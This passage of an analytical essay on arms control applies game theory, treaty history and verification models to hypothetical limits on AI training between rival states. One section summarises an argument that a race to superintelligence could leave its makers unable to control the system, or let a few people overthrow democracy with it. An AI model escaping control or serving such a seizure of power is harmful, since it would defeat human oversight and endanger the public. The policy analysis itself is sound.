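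If each side keeps all its bombers on a few airfields, whichever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. In a crisis, each then has a reason to attack first, even if both would prefer peace. If they both move their weapons onto submarines, which are hard to find, neither gains much by attacking first. Making its enemy's weapons harder to destroy therefore makes each side safer, because an enemy that can safely wait is less likely to shoot in a panic.

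*The Future of Arms Control*, an article Schelling published the same year, describes military preparations and even war as non-zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is not necessarily the other's gain. Because both sides can lose a war, enemies can help each other and remain enemies. On this view, arms control is an extension of military strategy and need not reduce the number of weapons.

In a preface to a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled that the idea surprised a scholar of class struggle and nuclear strategy, who had known that enemies could have common interests but had assumed that these were separate from what they were fighting about. In a nuclear crisis the two are connected, because the war that each side threatens to get its way is the same war that both want to avoid.

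Gavin, a historian, thinks that strategists of this school overemphasize technology. He argues that few modern wars began by accident or with a surprise attack unconnected to a political quarrel. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 followed American demands that both governments knew were likely to lead to war. Schelling himself departed from the goal of stability during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when he wrote a memo for President Kennedy on how to use nuclear weapons to signal resolve and frighten the Soviets into backing down.

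In Gavin's account, politics eased the danger before any treaty limited the American and Soviet arsenals. By 1963 the United States had committed to keeping West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin, while the United States still had an overwhelming lead in nuclear weapons. Relations worsened in the 1970s, after the two sides had signed treaties meant to stabilize them.

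This should caution anyone who expects limits on weapons to end a rivalry. But the 1963 settlement also poses a problem for Trachtenberg's argument, because the governments that reached it held opposing world views. Neither wanted a nuclear-armed West Germany, and neither had to change its mind about communism to reach an agreement.

### Why Americans backed the ABM Treaty

Supporters of an agreement may want different things from it, even within one government. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) links three purposes to three theories about why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and the militarist culture around them want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward shooting first want stability, which means limiting those weapons and keeping the ones that deter attack. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, which means limits that restrict those states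 more than peaceful ones.

Missile defence split President Nixon's administration between the last two groups. Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban it for the sake of stability. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American computers and electronics to produce a far better system than the Soviets could build, and wanted to exploit that lead. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites across the country.

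Congress upset these plans. That August the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase, and the vice president had to break the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund all twelve sites any time soon, while the Soviets faced no such obstacle. So they began to favour a strict limit, which their opponents in the administration already wanted for other reasons. In April 1970 the United States proposed at most one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the idea in principle.

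A few months later, Senate debates suggested that Congress might pay for more sites after all. The Pentagon regretted its offer, and in 1971 it began demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. Negotiators spent most of a year on this demand and a milder one for two to one, until Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one.

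Laird's side did win the right to continue research and some testing, and a clause letting either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. His side saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics were ready, while supporters of stability saw it as a permanent restriction on a dangerous weapon. In the 1980s advocates of disarmament joined the supporters of stability, because they thought countries without missile defences could safely make deep cuts in their missiles. By the late 1990s many of those who sought advantage believed the technology had matured, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw.

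The treaty thus lasted almost thirty years, although its American backers never agreed on what it was for. Maurer's finding that governments often use arms control to compete supports part of Trachtenberg's case. But Trachtenberg presents the treaty as a Soviet attempt to hold back American technology, whereas Laird's group expected the United States to come out ahead. Both governments could sign because they did not have to agree on who was winning.

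### Modus vivendi

The American philosopher John Rawls would have called such an agreement a modus vivendi. His typical example, in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators write the terms so that neither state would gain by breaking them, and so that everyone knows this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of national interest, which includes having a reputation for keeping treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

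In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, people with different religions or philosophies all accept the same principles as morally right, each for their own reasons. Believers may support toleration because their religion teaches that faith must be free, while secular liberals support it because they prize personal autonomy. To tell the two apart, Rawls asked whether each group would still support the principles if it became dominant. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so whichever side became strong enough would have abandoned toleration.

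A rival state also seems bound to abandon an agreement once the balance of power shifts in its favor. If states A and B accept equal caps on their training runs while they are equally strong, A may drop its cap once it has pulled ahead. The end of the ABM Treaty fits this pattern, because Russia in 2001 was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1972.

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could grow into something firmer. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless civil war. Over generations they came to value what it did for them. Most had never worked out how it fitted with the rest of their beliefs, so if they later noticed a conflict, they might revise those beliefs and keep toleration. Something similar could happen between states, but it would probably be harder, because American and Chinese officials don't grow up under a shared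 constitution and absorb its ideas, as the citizens Rawls was writing about do.

An overlapping consensus is also a very demanding standard. Ferrara's *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* defends Rawls against the philosopher John Gray by arguing that Rawls meant it as an ideal to strive for, or a yardstick for judging societies, not as an account of actual politics. If real democracies fall short of the ideal, treaties are hardly unusual in doing so too.

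A shift in power also does not automatically remove a shared interest. If A grows stronger, it will abandon the cap only if it now prefers a race without limits. It may still fear accidents, or know that B could do it terrible damage, and ask for a larger share instead. A and B can prepare for this by agreeing to review the terms every few years.

### The Antarctic Treaty

In Antarctica, rival states agreed on common rules without settling their territorial dispute. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims, but each kept the option of making its own. The Truman administration had suggested a multilateral arrangement in 1948, but every claimant except Britain and New Zealand immediately rejected it (Muntean, 2025, *One century of US policy toward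 Antarctica*).

Ten years later all seven agreed to negotiate. Rival countries had cooperated in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, an 18-month research programme in 1957–58. The United States had also adopted an idea from Julio Escudero, a Chilean, that countries should keep their claims but not enforce them. The American military chiefs had doubts about inviting the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower's officials answered that the Soviets were already in Antarctica and would not leave just because they weren't invited.

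Twelve states signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959). Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty counts as giving up a territorial claim, weakening the basis for one, or changing a state's position on another state's claim. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one during that time.

This second part of the article made common rules possible. Suppose British scientists had built a hut on land that Argentina claimed. Without Article IV, Britain could have cited the hut as evidence of ownership, so Argentina would have had to object. Under the article, the hut does not count as evidence, so Argentina can leave it alone. A claimant can also admit foreign inspectors without weakening its claim. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and allows observers from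 the countries that take part in its meetings to inspect any station at any time. By 1964 the United States had made its first unannounced inspection of other countries' stations.

Beck notes that some commentators saw the treaty as a lost opportunity to settle sovereignty or put the whole region under international control. The failure of 1948 suggests that the opportunity was never very good. In the US Senate, which approved the treaty by 66 votes to 21, opponents doubted that the Soviets would keep their word. The treaty has outlasted the Soviet Union, and Britain and Argentina both stayed in it during their 1982 war over the Falkland Islands, which lie outside the treaty area. A modus vivendi can evidently survive a large shift in power, though it helped that nobody expected Antarctica to decide the Cold War.

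Adding to the common rules is harder, because the countries that take part in the treaty's meetings must all approve a new measure. The commission that manages marine life in the surrounding ocean also works by consensus, and in 2026 it failed for the tenth year running to create a new marine reserve (Heath 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). China and Russia had blocked such reserves for a decade, according to Walters (2026, *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*).

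A and B could still borrow from Article IV. If B has data centres in a province that A considers occupied territory, the two could agree that listing them has no bearing on who owns the province.

### The bargaining range

Two states may want an agreement and still find no terms that suit them both. They gain by avoiding competition, but each also wants the best possible deal on whatever divides them. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes this as the basic trade-off in deciding whether to negotiate.

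Suppose, using invented numbers, that the power from advanced AI is worth 100 points. A and B can race for it, or they can divide it by agreement, for example by fixing how much computing capacity each may use. The winner of a race takes all 100 points, but each side loses 20 through spending, accidents and skipped safety tests. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 50 points from a race minus the 20 it loses, which leaves 30. A will therefore accept any deal that gives it at least 30 points. B also needs 30, so it will let A have up to 70. Any division between these limits is better for both sides than a race, and political scientists call this interval the bargaining range.

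More generally, let *p* be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and *q* be B's estimate of A's chance. A needs at least 100*p* − 20 points, and B will concede at most 100*q* + 20, capped at 100. A deal acceptable to both exists only if *p* exceeds *q* by no more than 0.4, which is their combined loss from racing (40 points) divided by the value of the prize (100 points).

| What A and B expect | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Bargaining range |
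|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the race is even | 30 | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| A is 95% sure it will win; B thinks the race is even | 75 | 70 | None |
| Both are 95% sure A will win | 75 | 100 | 75 to 100 |
| A is 95% sure it will win and B thinks the race is even, but the loser soon catches up, so the winner gets 60 and the loser 40 | 39 | 70 | 39 to 70 |
| Each is 80% sure it will win | 60 | 40 | None |

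When A expects a lasting, decisive lead and B does not believe in it, the bargaining range disappears. If B does believe in it, a range exists in theory, but B would have to give up at least three quarters of the prize and then trust a much stronger A to leave it the rest. B's government might prefer to go without a deal or sabotage A's project. If B insists on equal terms, as the Soviets did over missile defence, no deal is possible whether or not B believes in A's lead. A lead that soon fades is much less of an obstacle to a deal, because A has less to gain by holding out for it.

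Uncertainty about who will lead can restore the range of deals both sides would accept. If B's companies release a surprisingly good model, and A comes to think the race is even, the least that A will accept falls from 75 to 30. But both sides have to be uncertain. If each is 80% sure of winning, no deal is possible, even though an outside observer may call the race uncertain. Laird and Packard behaved much as the bargaining model predicts. They accepted a low, equal limit when they expected Congress to hold the United States back, and demanded four sites to one when they expected to be able to build more.

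How much each side would lose without a deal matters as much as the odds. If each side lost only 2 points by racing, the range in an even race would shrink to between 48 and 52, and a small disagreement about the odds would remove it. Weisiger thinks leaders today see little harm in failing to agree on nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made an earlier generation aware of the danger, and nothing comparable has happened since relations among the great powers worsened.

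Even with a wide range, each side may hold out for better terms, and a government that seems eager invites its rival to demand concessions on other disputes. Weisiger suggests that China's handling of its hotline with Washington follows this logic. The more the Americans stress the line's importance, the more China can show its resolve by not answering.

States can sometimes create a range of deals they would both accept by combining issues. In *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) proposed that China and the United States both stop producing material for nuclear weapons. They admitted that this would benefit the United States more, because the United States already had more material than it needed, while China probably wanted the option of making more. They therefore recommended including the proposal in a package that would also give China something it wanted.

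### Relative gains

So far A and B have cared only about their own results. Rivals may also care about which of them gains more, because that side could use its new strength against the other. Scholars call this a concern for relative gains.

In the even race, each side expects 30 points without a deal. A deal that gives A 40 and B 60 would leave A better off by 10 and B by 30. Suppose each side subtracts half of its rival's gain from its own. A then counts the deal as 10 minus 15, a loss of 5, and refuses. The bargaining range narrows from 30–70 to about 43–57. If each side subtracts all of its rival's gain, only the equal split remains, and each side counts its net gain from that split as zero.

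Trachtenberg's argument is more persuasive as a claim that China and Russia are close to this extreme. A state that wants above all to displace the United States will judge every agreement by how it changes the gap between them. But a government that cared only about the gap would be indifferent to a nuclear war that ruined both countries equally, and it is hard to believe this of Moscow or Beijing. A state with a more moderate concern for relative gains would reject lopsided deals but could still accept balanced ones.

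A deal can be balanced without treating both sides identically. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's, as Maurer notes. But the Americans also promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home. Rivals may also sign because each expects to gain an advantage in the long run, although one of them is probably mistaken.

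Relative gains matter less when the danger comes from outside the rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and sometimes worked together to do so. Gavin thinks the United States and China may share an interest in controlling how new military technologies spread to other states and to armed groups. If A and B both keep terrorists from obtaining models that can help design a biological weapon, both are safer, and neither has to give up a lead over the other.

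## Trust and what can replace it

Before A caps its training runs under a deal that suits both sides, it needs a reason to expect that B will cap its own. One possible reason is trust, the belief that the other side will keep an agreement even when it could gain by breaking it. A may also expect B to comply because B would lose more than it gained by cheating, or because A would notice the cheating in time to respond. Such confidence rests on incentives and evidence, so A can have it in a government that it considers thoroughly dishonest, much as a bank can lend to a stranger if it holds the deeds to the stranger's house.

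Defending the Obama administration's 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Secretary of State John Kerry said that nothing in the text depended on promises or trust. Soviet officials used to argue the opposite. Roland Timerbaev, a senior official in the Soviet foreign ministry, wrote in 1983 that agreements to restrain the arms race had to rest on a certain degree of mutual trust. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, describe both positions and take a view closer to Timerbaev's. Two games help show how much incentives and evidence can achieve without trust.

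### The stag hunt

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who sees a hare may run after it because he cannot be sure the others will stay.

For A and B, staying at the post means holding back on dangerous AI, and chasing the hare means racing. The table gives A's payoffs in this game and in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state does best by racing while its rival holds back. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

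| What A and B do | Symbol | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B holds back | T | 3 | 5 |
| Both hold back | R | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | P | 2 | 1 |
| A holds back, B races | S | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, A gets 4 points if both states hold back and 3 if it races while B holds back, so its only reason to race is the worry that B will. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B holds back. If A holds back, it expects 4*p* points. If it races, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* is at least 2/3.

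Two governments that both want mutual restraint will therefore race if each thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, even when neither is greedy or mistaken about its own interests. If monitoring raises both estimates to 70%, both will hold back, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

The general threshold is (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). It falls when mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with racing alone, and rises when a state has more to lose by being the only one to hold back.

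### A race to superintelligence

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They focus on artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and model the choice to race for it as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

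They take their premises from people who favour racing to build superintelligence. These premises are that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, that governments know this, and that governments care above all about their own survival.

If all that is true, Katzke and Futerman reply, China would see an American project as a mortal threat. It might attack the data centres before the project was finished, or steal the model and keep pace. Even if the project survived, its makers might lose control of the system, since a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would then be just as dangerous to them. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own democracy. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning the race,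 and would race only if it expected the other to.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. In their illustrative example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. This reading assumes that each cell of their table lists the second player's payoff first. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

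That result depends heavily on the value of zero for lone restraint. Zero is only one point worse than a mutual race, although under the first premise the loser will be at the winner's mercy. If lone restraint is worth −7 instead, the threshold rises from one in nine to one in two.

Another example in the same paper leads to a much stricter requirement. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. They count a Chinese superintelligence as equally disastrous whether or not China controls it. The United States then goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would not build one, which would require very good verification.

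The claim that each side prefers restraint to victory is also weaker than it looks. A government that trusts its engineers may believe the risk of losing control of the technology is close to zero. The danger to democracy will not deter a ruling party that does not want democracy, and it may even tempt the officials who would end up in charge. A state that thinks this way faces the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, whatever its rival thinks.

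The premise of a decisive advantage is also open to doubt, given James Fearon's argument about hidden and mobile nuclear forces. But Katzke and Futerman adopt it only for the sake of argument. If it is false, the best reason for a desperate race disappears, and so does their reason to expect a stag hunt. Their case is strongest against people who think superintelligence would be both decisive and very hard to control, because those people have little reason to want to win the race.

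### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help. Even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would do better by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Repetition can change this, because B can respond next year to what A does this year. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested the idea in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited scholars to submit computer programs that would play the game against one another over many rounds, using the payoffs in the table. The simplest entry, "tit for tat", won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Tit for tat won again in a second, larger tournament, where all the entrants knew the first result.

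Axelrod also pointed to the trenches of the First World War, where British and German units facing each other for months often avoided shooting to kill. They were enemies under orders to fight, but each side knew the other would still be there the next day and could shoot back. He concluded that cooperation depends less on trust than on whether both sides expect to keep meeting.

His programs always had an accurate record of their opponents' last move, but A cannot be sure what B has done in its data centres. Under tit for tat, cheating that goes undetected is not punished, and a mistaken report can lead two players to take turns punishing each other for an offence that neither committed.

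To see how good A's monitoring must be, let *q* be the chance that A catches B cheating in any one year, and let *d* be the weight that B gives to next year relative to this one. *d* is less than 1 because governments are impatient and the relationship may end. Suppose also that once A catches B, both race forever, though real responses to a violation are usually milder.

By cheating for a year, B gains T − R. If A catches it, B gets P instead of R in every later year. That costs *d*(R − P) next year, *d*²(R − P) the year after, and so on, which adds up to *d*(R − P)/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay if the gain is no larger than this loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it:

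T − R ≤ *q* × *d*(R − P)/(1 − *d*)

Solving for *q* gives the minimum quality of monitoring:

***q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − R) / (*d*(R − P))**

The condition is the same if B plans to go on cheating until A catches it.

Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and *d* = 0.9. B then loses 18 points if A detects its cheating. If T = 5, a year of cheating gains B 2 points, and A needs only a 0.11 chance of catching it. If T = 20, the gain is 17 points, and *q* must be about 0.94. If T = 25, the gain is 22 points, and even certain detection would not deter B, because B keeps what it gained in the year before A responds. This is the problem of breakout, which means leaving or breaking a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond.

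A faster response can solve this problem. Suppose the 22-point gain builds up evenly over the year, and A can check and respond every quarter. B then gains only 5.5 points before A's first chance to react, and a 29% chance of detection per quarter is enough to deter B. The two states could also lower T itself by choosing limits that leave a cheating state far from any useful advantage.

Impatience has the opposite effect. If B's leaders expect to lose power soon, *d* might be 0.5, and A would have to be certain of catching them even with T at 5. But as Fearon pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states that expect to live with an agreement for decades also have more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign.

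Incentives can replace trust entirely when T, the payoff from defecting while the other state cooperates, is modest. AI is a difficult case because nobody knows how large T is. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage that the winner can safely use, T is enormous, and only monitoring that catches a project well before completion would work. If the winner is likely to lose control of the superintelligence, T may be lower than R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The two states would then be in a stag hunt, where each does best by cooperating as long as the other does.

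### Costly signals

A government also may not know which of these games its rival is playing. In Kydd's (2000) theory, to trust a state is to think it would probably rather return cooperation than exploit it. A benign state has the preferences of the stag hunt, and a hostile state has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but can only guess its rival's.

Talk will not show whether a state is benign, because a hostile state can make the same friendly speeches. A costly signal may, if it is an action that a benign state would take and a hostile state would not. Kydd found that two benign states can reassure each other if they are more willing than hostile states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose B dismantles some of the weapons it would need for an attack. If A exploits the move, B suffers whatever its intentions were. But a hostile B also gives up a chance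 of conquest, so it loses more by disarming.

In the model, the two states play twice, and the first round usually matters less than the second. If the first round matters too little, hostile states cooperate in it so they can exploit the other side's trust in the second. If it matters too much, frightened benign states will not take the risk. Kydd argued that some stakes between these extremes always exist, however deep the distrust. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* similarly recommends step-by-step agreements that test the other side's good faith at limited risk.

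*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. The computer paired them at random and made each player benign or hostile by varying the money each outcome paid. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes of the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those of the second.

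The players mostly reacted in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest first-round stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that the player was benign. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes had been in the middle of the range.

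But players cooperated much less often than Kydd's theory predicted, and initial distrust mattered far more. When players started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at middling stakes.

The payoffs in the experiment suggest why governments might do no better. For a signal to separate the two types perfectly at one-in-three odds, the first-round stakes must be between two-thirds and twice those of the second round, which is a wide range. At one-in-ten odds, they must be between 0.2 and 0.25 times those of the second round. A suitable gesture still exists, but two suspicious governments would be unlikely to find it. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for national leaders, though leaders also have to guess at payoffs that the students could see on a screen.

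Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who made a series of concessions that an expansionist would have had little reason to make. Gorbachev also released the dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile and relaxed censorship. Some political scientists think such domestic reforms are especially useful for building trust between deeply hostile states. Washington could gain little military advantage from a freer Soviet press, so Gorbachev could make a large gesture without having to find a concession big enough to be convincing but small enough to be safe.

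### Reagan and Gorbachev

Nicholas Wheeler, an international relations scholar at the University of Birmingham, doubts that costly signals are enough to build trust, because the receiver decides whether a signal was costly. In November 1977 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt flew to Jerusalem and recognised Israel in front of its parliament, at great risk to himself. Wheeler argues that even this did not convince Prime Minister Menachem Begin that Sadat wanted peace.

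Wheeler set out an alternative in the 2018 book *Trusting Enemies*. When leaders meet face to face, they pick up clues about each other's character that official messages don't carry. If each recognises that the other may be acting out of fear, they may form a bond and come to care about each other's security. When this bond is at its strongest, they stop calculating whether the other will betray them. They can then read each other's signals correctly.

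The main example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a class of missiles. At the signing, President Ronald Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Wheeler and colleagues object to separating trust from verification. They argue that Gorbachev had to trust Reagan before he could accept inspections, because admitting American inspectors made both him and his country vulnerable.

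Gorbachev first met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985, where they pledged not to seek military superiority. The following year, Gorbachev accepted on-site inspections in the Stockholm talks on military activities in Europe, over the objections of the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. The chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and nearly agreed to abolish all nuclear weapons, but the deal failed because Reagan would not give up his plan for a missile shield. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan in private as he had before.

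Gorbachev made the main concessions in 1987, and the Americans made no equivalent ones. In February he stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to the shield. In June he agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July he offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe.

Other scholars also give trust a large role. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a story of developing trust. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, writes that the missiles would never have left Europe if the two leaders had not come to trust each other.

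One objection is that the Soviet economy was failing and any leader would have had to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped Gorbachev win support at home but deny that it was enough. His closest competitors for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have chosen confrontation under the same pressure. This is a good argument against a purely economic explanation. It is a weaker argument that trust in Reagan was the missing cause, because Gorbachev also differed from his rivals in his ideas about security, which he held before he knew Reagan well.

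### Separating trust from calculation

Kydd's theory and Wheeler's can both explain why Gorbachev took risks, so his taking them is not evidence for one theory over the other. The theories differ on what went on in the leaders' minds and who should have been persuaded.

Wheeler proposes looking for two kinds of evidence. The leaders should speak of a bond, and they should no longer weigh the risk that the other will deceive them. Leaders often speak warmly of each other, but they can easily fake it. After meeting Kim Jong-un in Singapore in 2018, President Donald Trump spoke of a "very special bond" and said he trusted the North Korean leader. Their next summit failed, and North Korea resumed testing short-range missiles. In *Roundtable XI-4*, a debate on Wheeler's book (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), Janice Gross Stein took this as a sign that personal trust could not overcome a dispute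 over substance. Wheeler answered that one or both men might have been pretending.

Records made at the time are better evidence than speeches or memoirs, and they do not always support Wheeler's case. In his memoirs, Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone. At the meeting, however, he accused the American administration of extortion, and afterwards he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new. He kept making concessions after that, but he was plainly still calculating.

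The Americans had also given Gorbachev evidence for judging whether concessions were safe. According to Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, the administration had decided not to undermine the Soviet system or gloat over Soviet concessions. Each time Gorbachev gave something up and Washington did not exploit it, even a purely calculating Soviet leader would have had reason to concede a little more.

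Another test is when intelligence analysts, who knew Gorbachev only through his actions, changed their minds. If costly signals were enough to persuade Reagan, the analysts should have been persuaded at about the same time, but if the personal bond was essential, they should have lagged well behind. Reagan said in Moscow in the spring of 1988 that he no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an evil empire. A senior CIA analyst later recalled that sceptics could still make a case until that autumn, when Gorbachev restructured the leadership. A gap of a few months is too short to settle the question, and Reagan had seen the same reforms as the analysts.

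Comparing pairs of leaders is more informative. Sadat and Begin disliked each other intensely, yet with American mediation they made a peace that has lasted. Stein concludes that most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat's intentions correctly without any bond with him. Wheeler replies that Begin did not, and that the agreement needed President Jimmy Carter's help. Even so, the two signatories evidently did not need a bond with each other. President George H. W. Bush also did not need to stop calculating to work with Gorbachev. He left their 1989 summit in Malta with a good opinion of Gorbachev, but a few months later he worried about whether Gorbachev would keep his word not to use force in the Baltic republics.

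The best evidence for Wheeler's argument would be a case where a leader took a serious risk after a meeting that brought no new concession, and did so against the advice of officials who had the same information. Gorbachev's decisions after Reykjavik come close. They suggest that personal trust can help a leader take a first step that a cautious bureaucracy would refuse.

Trust between leaders is less useful for keeping an agreement, because their officials and successors do not share it. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that without strict inspections, neither Reagan nor Gorbachev could have won over the sceptics in his own government. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, long after both had left office. In Wheeler's account, the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, also came to trust each other, and they began a peace process at Lahore in 1999. Pakistan's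 army chief, Pervez Musharraf, did not share that trust, and he destroyed the process by attacking India at Kargil.

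## Verification and the secrets it exposes

Officials who inherit an agreement from leaders who trusted each other still need a way to tell whether the other side is keeping it. They depend on monitoring, the collection of information about what a state does, and on verification, the use of that information to judge compliance. In unilateral monitoring, a state collects information without the other state's help, using spies or "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and similar equipment. Cooperative monitoring needs the other state's permission or help, as when a government admits inspectors or declares how many missiles it has.

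Inspectors who visit an air base to look for banned missiles will also see how thick the shelters are, where the guards stand and how many of the aircraft can fly. Access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

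### The watcher and the armer

Arms races are puzzling because they waste money. If two rivals can foresee roughly how a race will end, they could agree on that result now and save the money. Yet states rarely do this, and in 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state that wants to prove it is not arming can let the other side look.

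In their model, state A watches, state B may arm, and the two are dividing something they dispute, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions, a plot to overthrow its government, or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or refuses. If B accepts, it also decides whether to invest secretly in new weapons. If the investment succeeds, B becomes stronger and everyone knows it. If it fails, B can try again. A has some chance of detecting a failed attempt, and a better chance if B is open. A version in which both states watch and both may arm gives similar results.

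Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or acts against it. B has a reason to stay closed even when A knows that B is arming, because anything else A learned would help A in a conflict. Under a deal, B gives up arming, and A gives B a larger share than B could get by its present strength alone. If A catches B cheating, B loses this reward.

### How much A must be able to see

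In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, A relies on unilateral monitoring. B will keep the deal only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. Let *d* be the weight that the states give to the next period relative to this one, *a* the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds, *q* the chance that A detects a failed attempt, and *k* the cost of the attempt. Let *G* be the gain from successful arming, compared with what B would get if A caught and punished it. Finally, let *V* be the surplus, meaning everything the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict. The surplus is also the most that A can offer as a reward. A closed deal is possible if and only if:

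***d*[*a* + *q*(1 − *a*)]*V* ≥ *daG* − *k***

The left side is the surplus multiplied by the chance that B will lose it. B loses it if the attempt succeeds, because its new strength is then obvious, or if the attempt fails and A notices. The right side is what B expects to gain from arming, minus the cost.

In an example with invented numbers, *d* is 0.95 and each period is worth 1 point to the two states together, so the whole future is worth 20 points. A conflict today would leave A with 13 points and B with 3, and would destroy the other 4, which are the surplus. If B armed successfully, it could claim 15 points, a gain of 12. Each attempt takes 0.2 points from B and has a 0.1 chance of success. The right side of the inequality is then 0.94 and the left side is 0.38 + 3.42*q*, so A needs a detection chance of at least 0.16 per period. If B's gain from successful arming were 16 points instead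 of 12, with all else unchanged, the right side would be 1.32 and A would need a chance of about 0.27.

These chances are low because B usually has to try many times before it succeeds, and each attempt gives A another chance to catch it. With a detection chance of 0.16, A would have about a 60% chance of catching a persistent cheat before it succeeded.

A has to see more when B could arm quickly or when arming would shift the balance of power more. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country with skilled nuclear engineers needs closer watching than one without them. A limit of a hundred warheads is also easier to verify than a ban, because a few hidden warheads affect the balance of power much less if B already has a hundred. Cheating is harder to spot if the forbidden equipment looks like something civilians use.

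### How much B can afford to show

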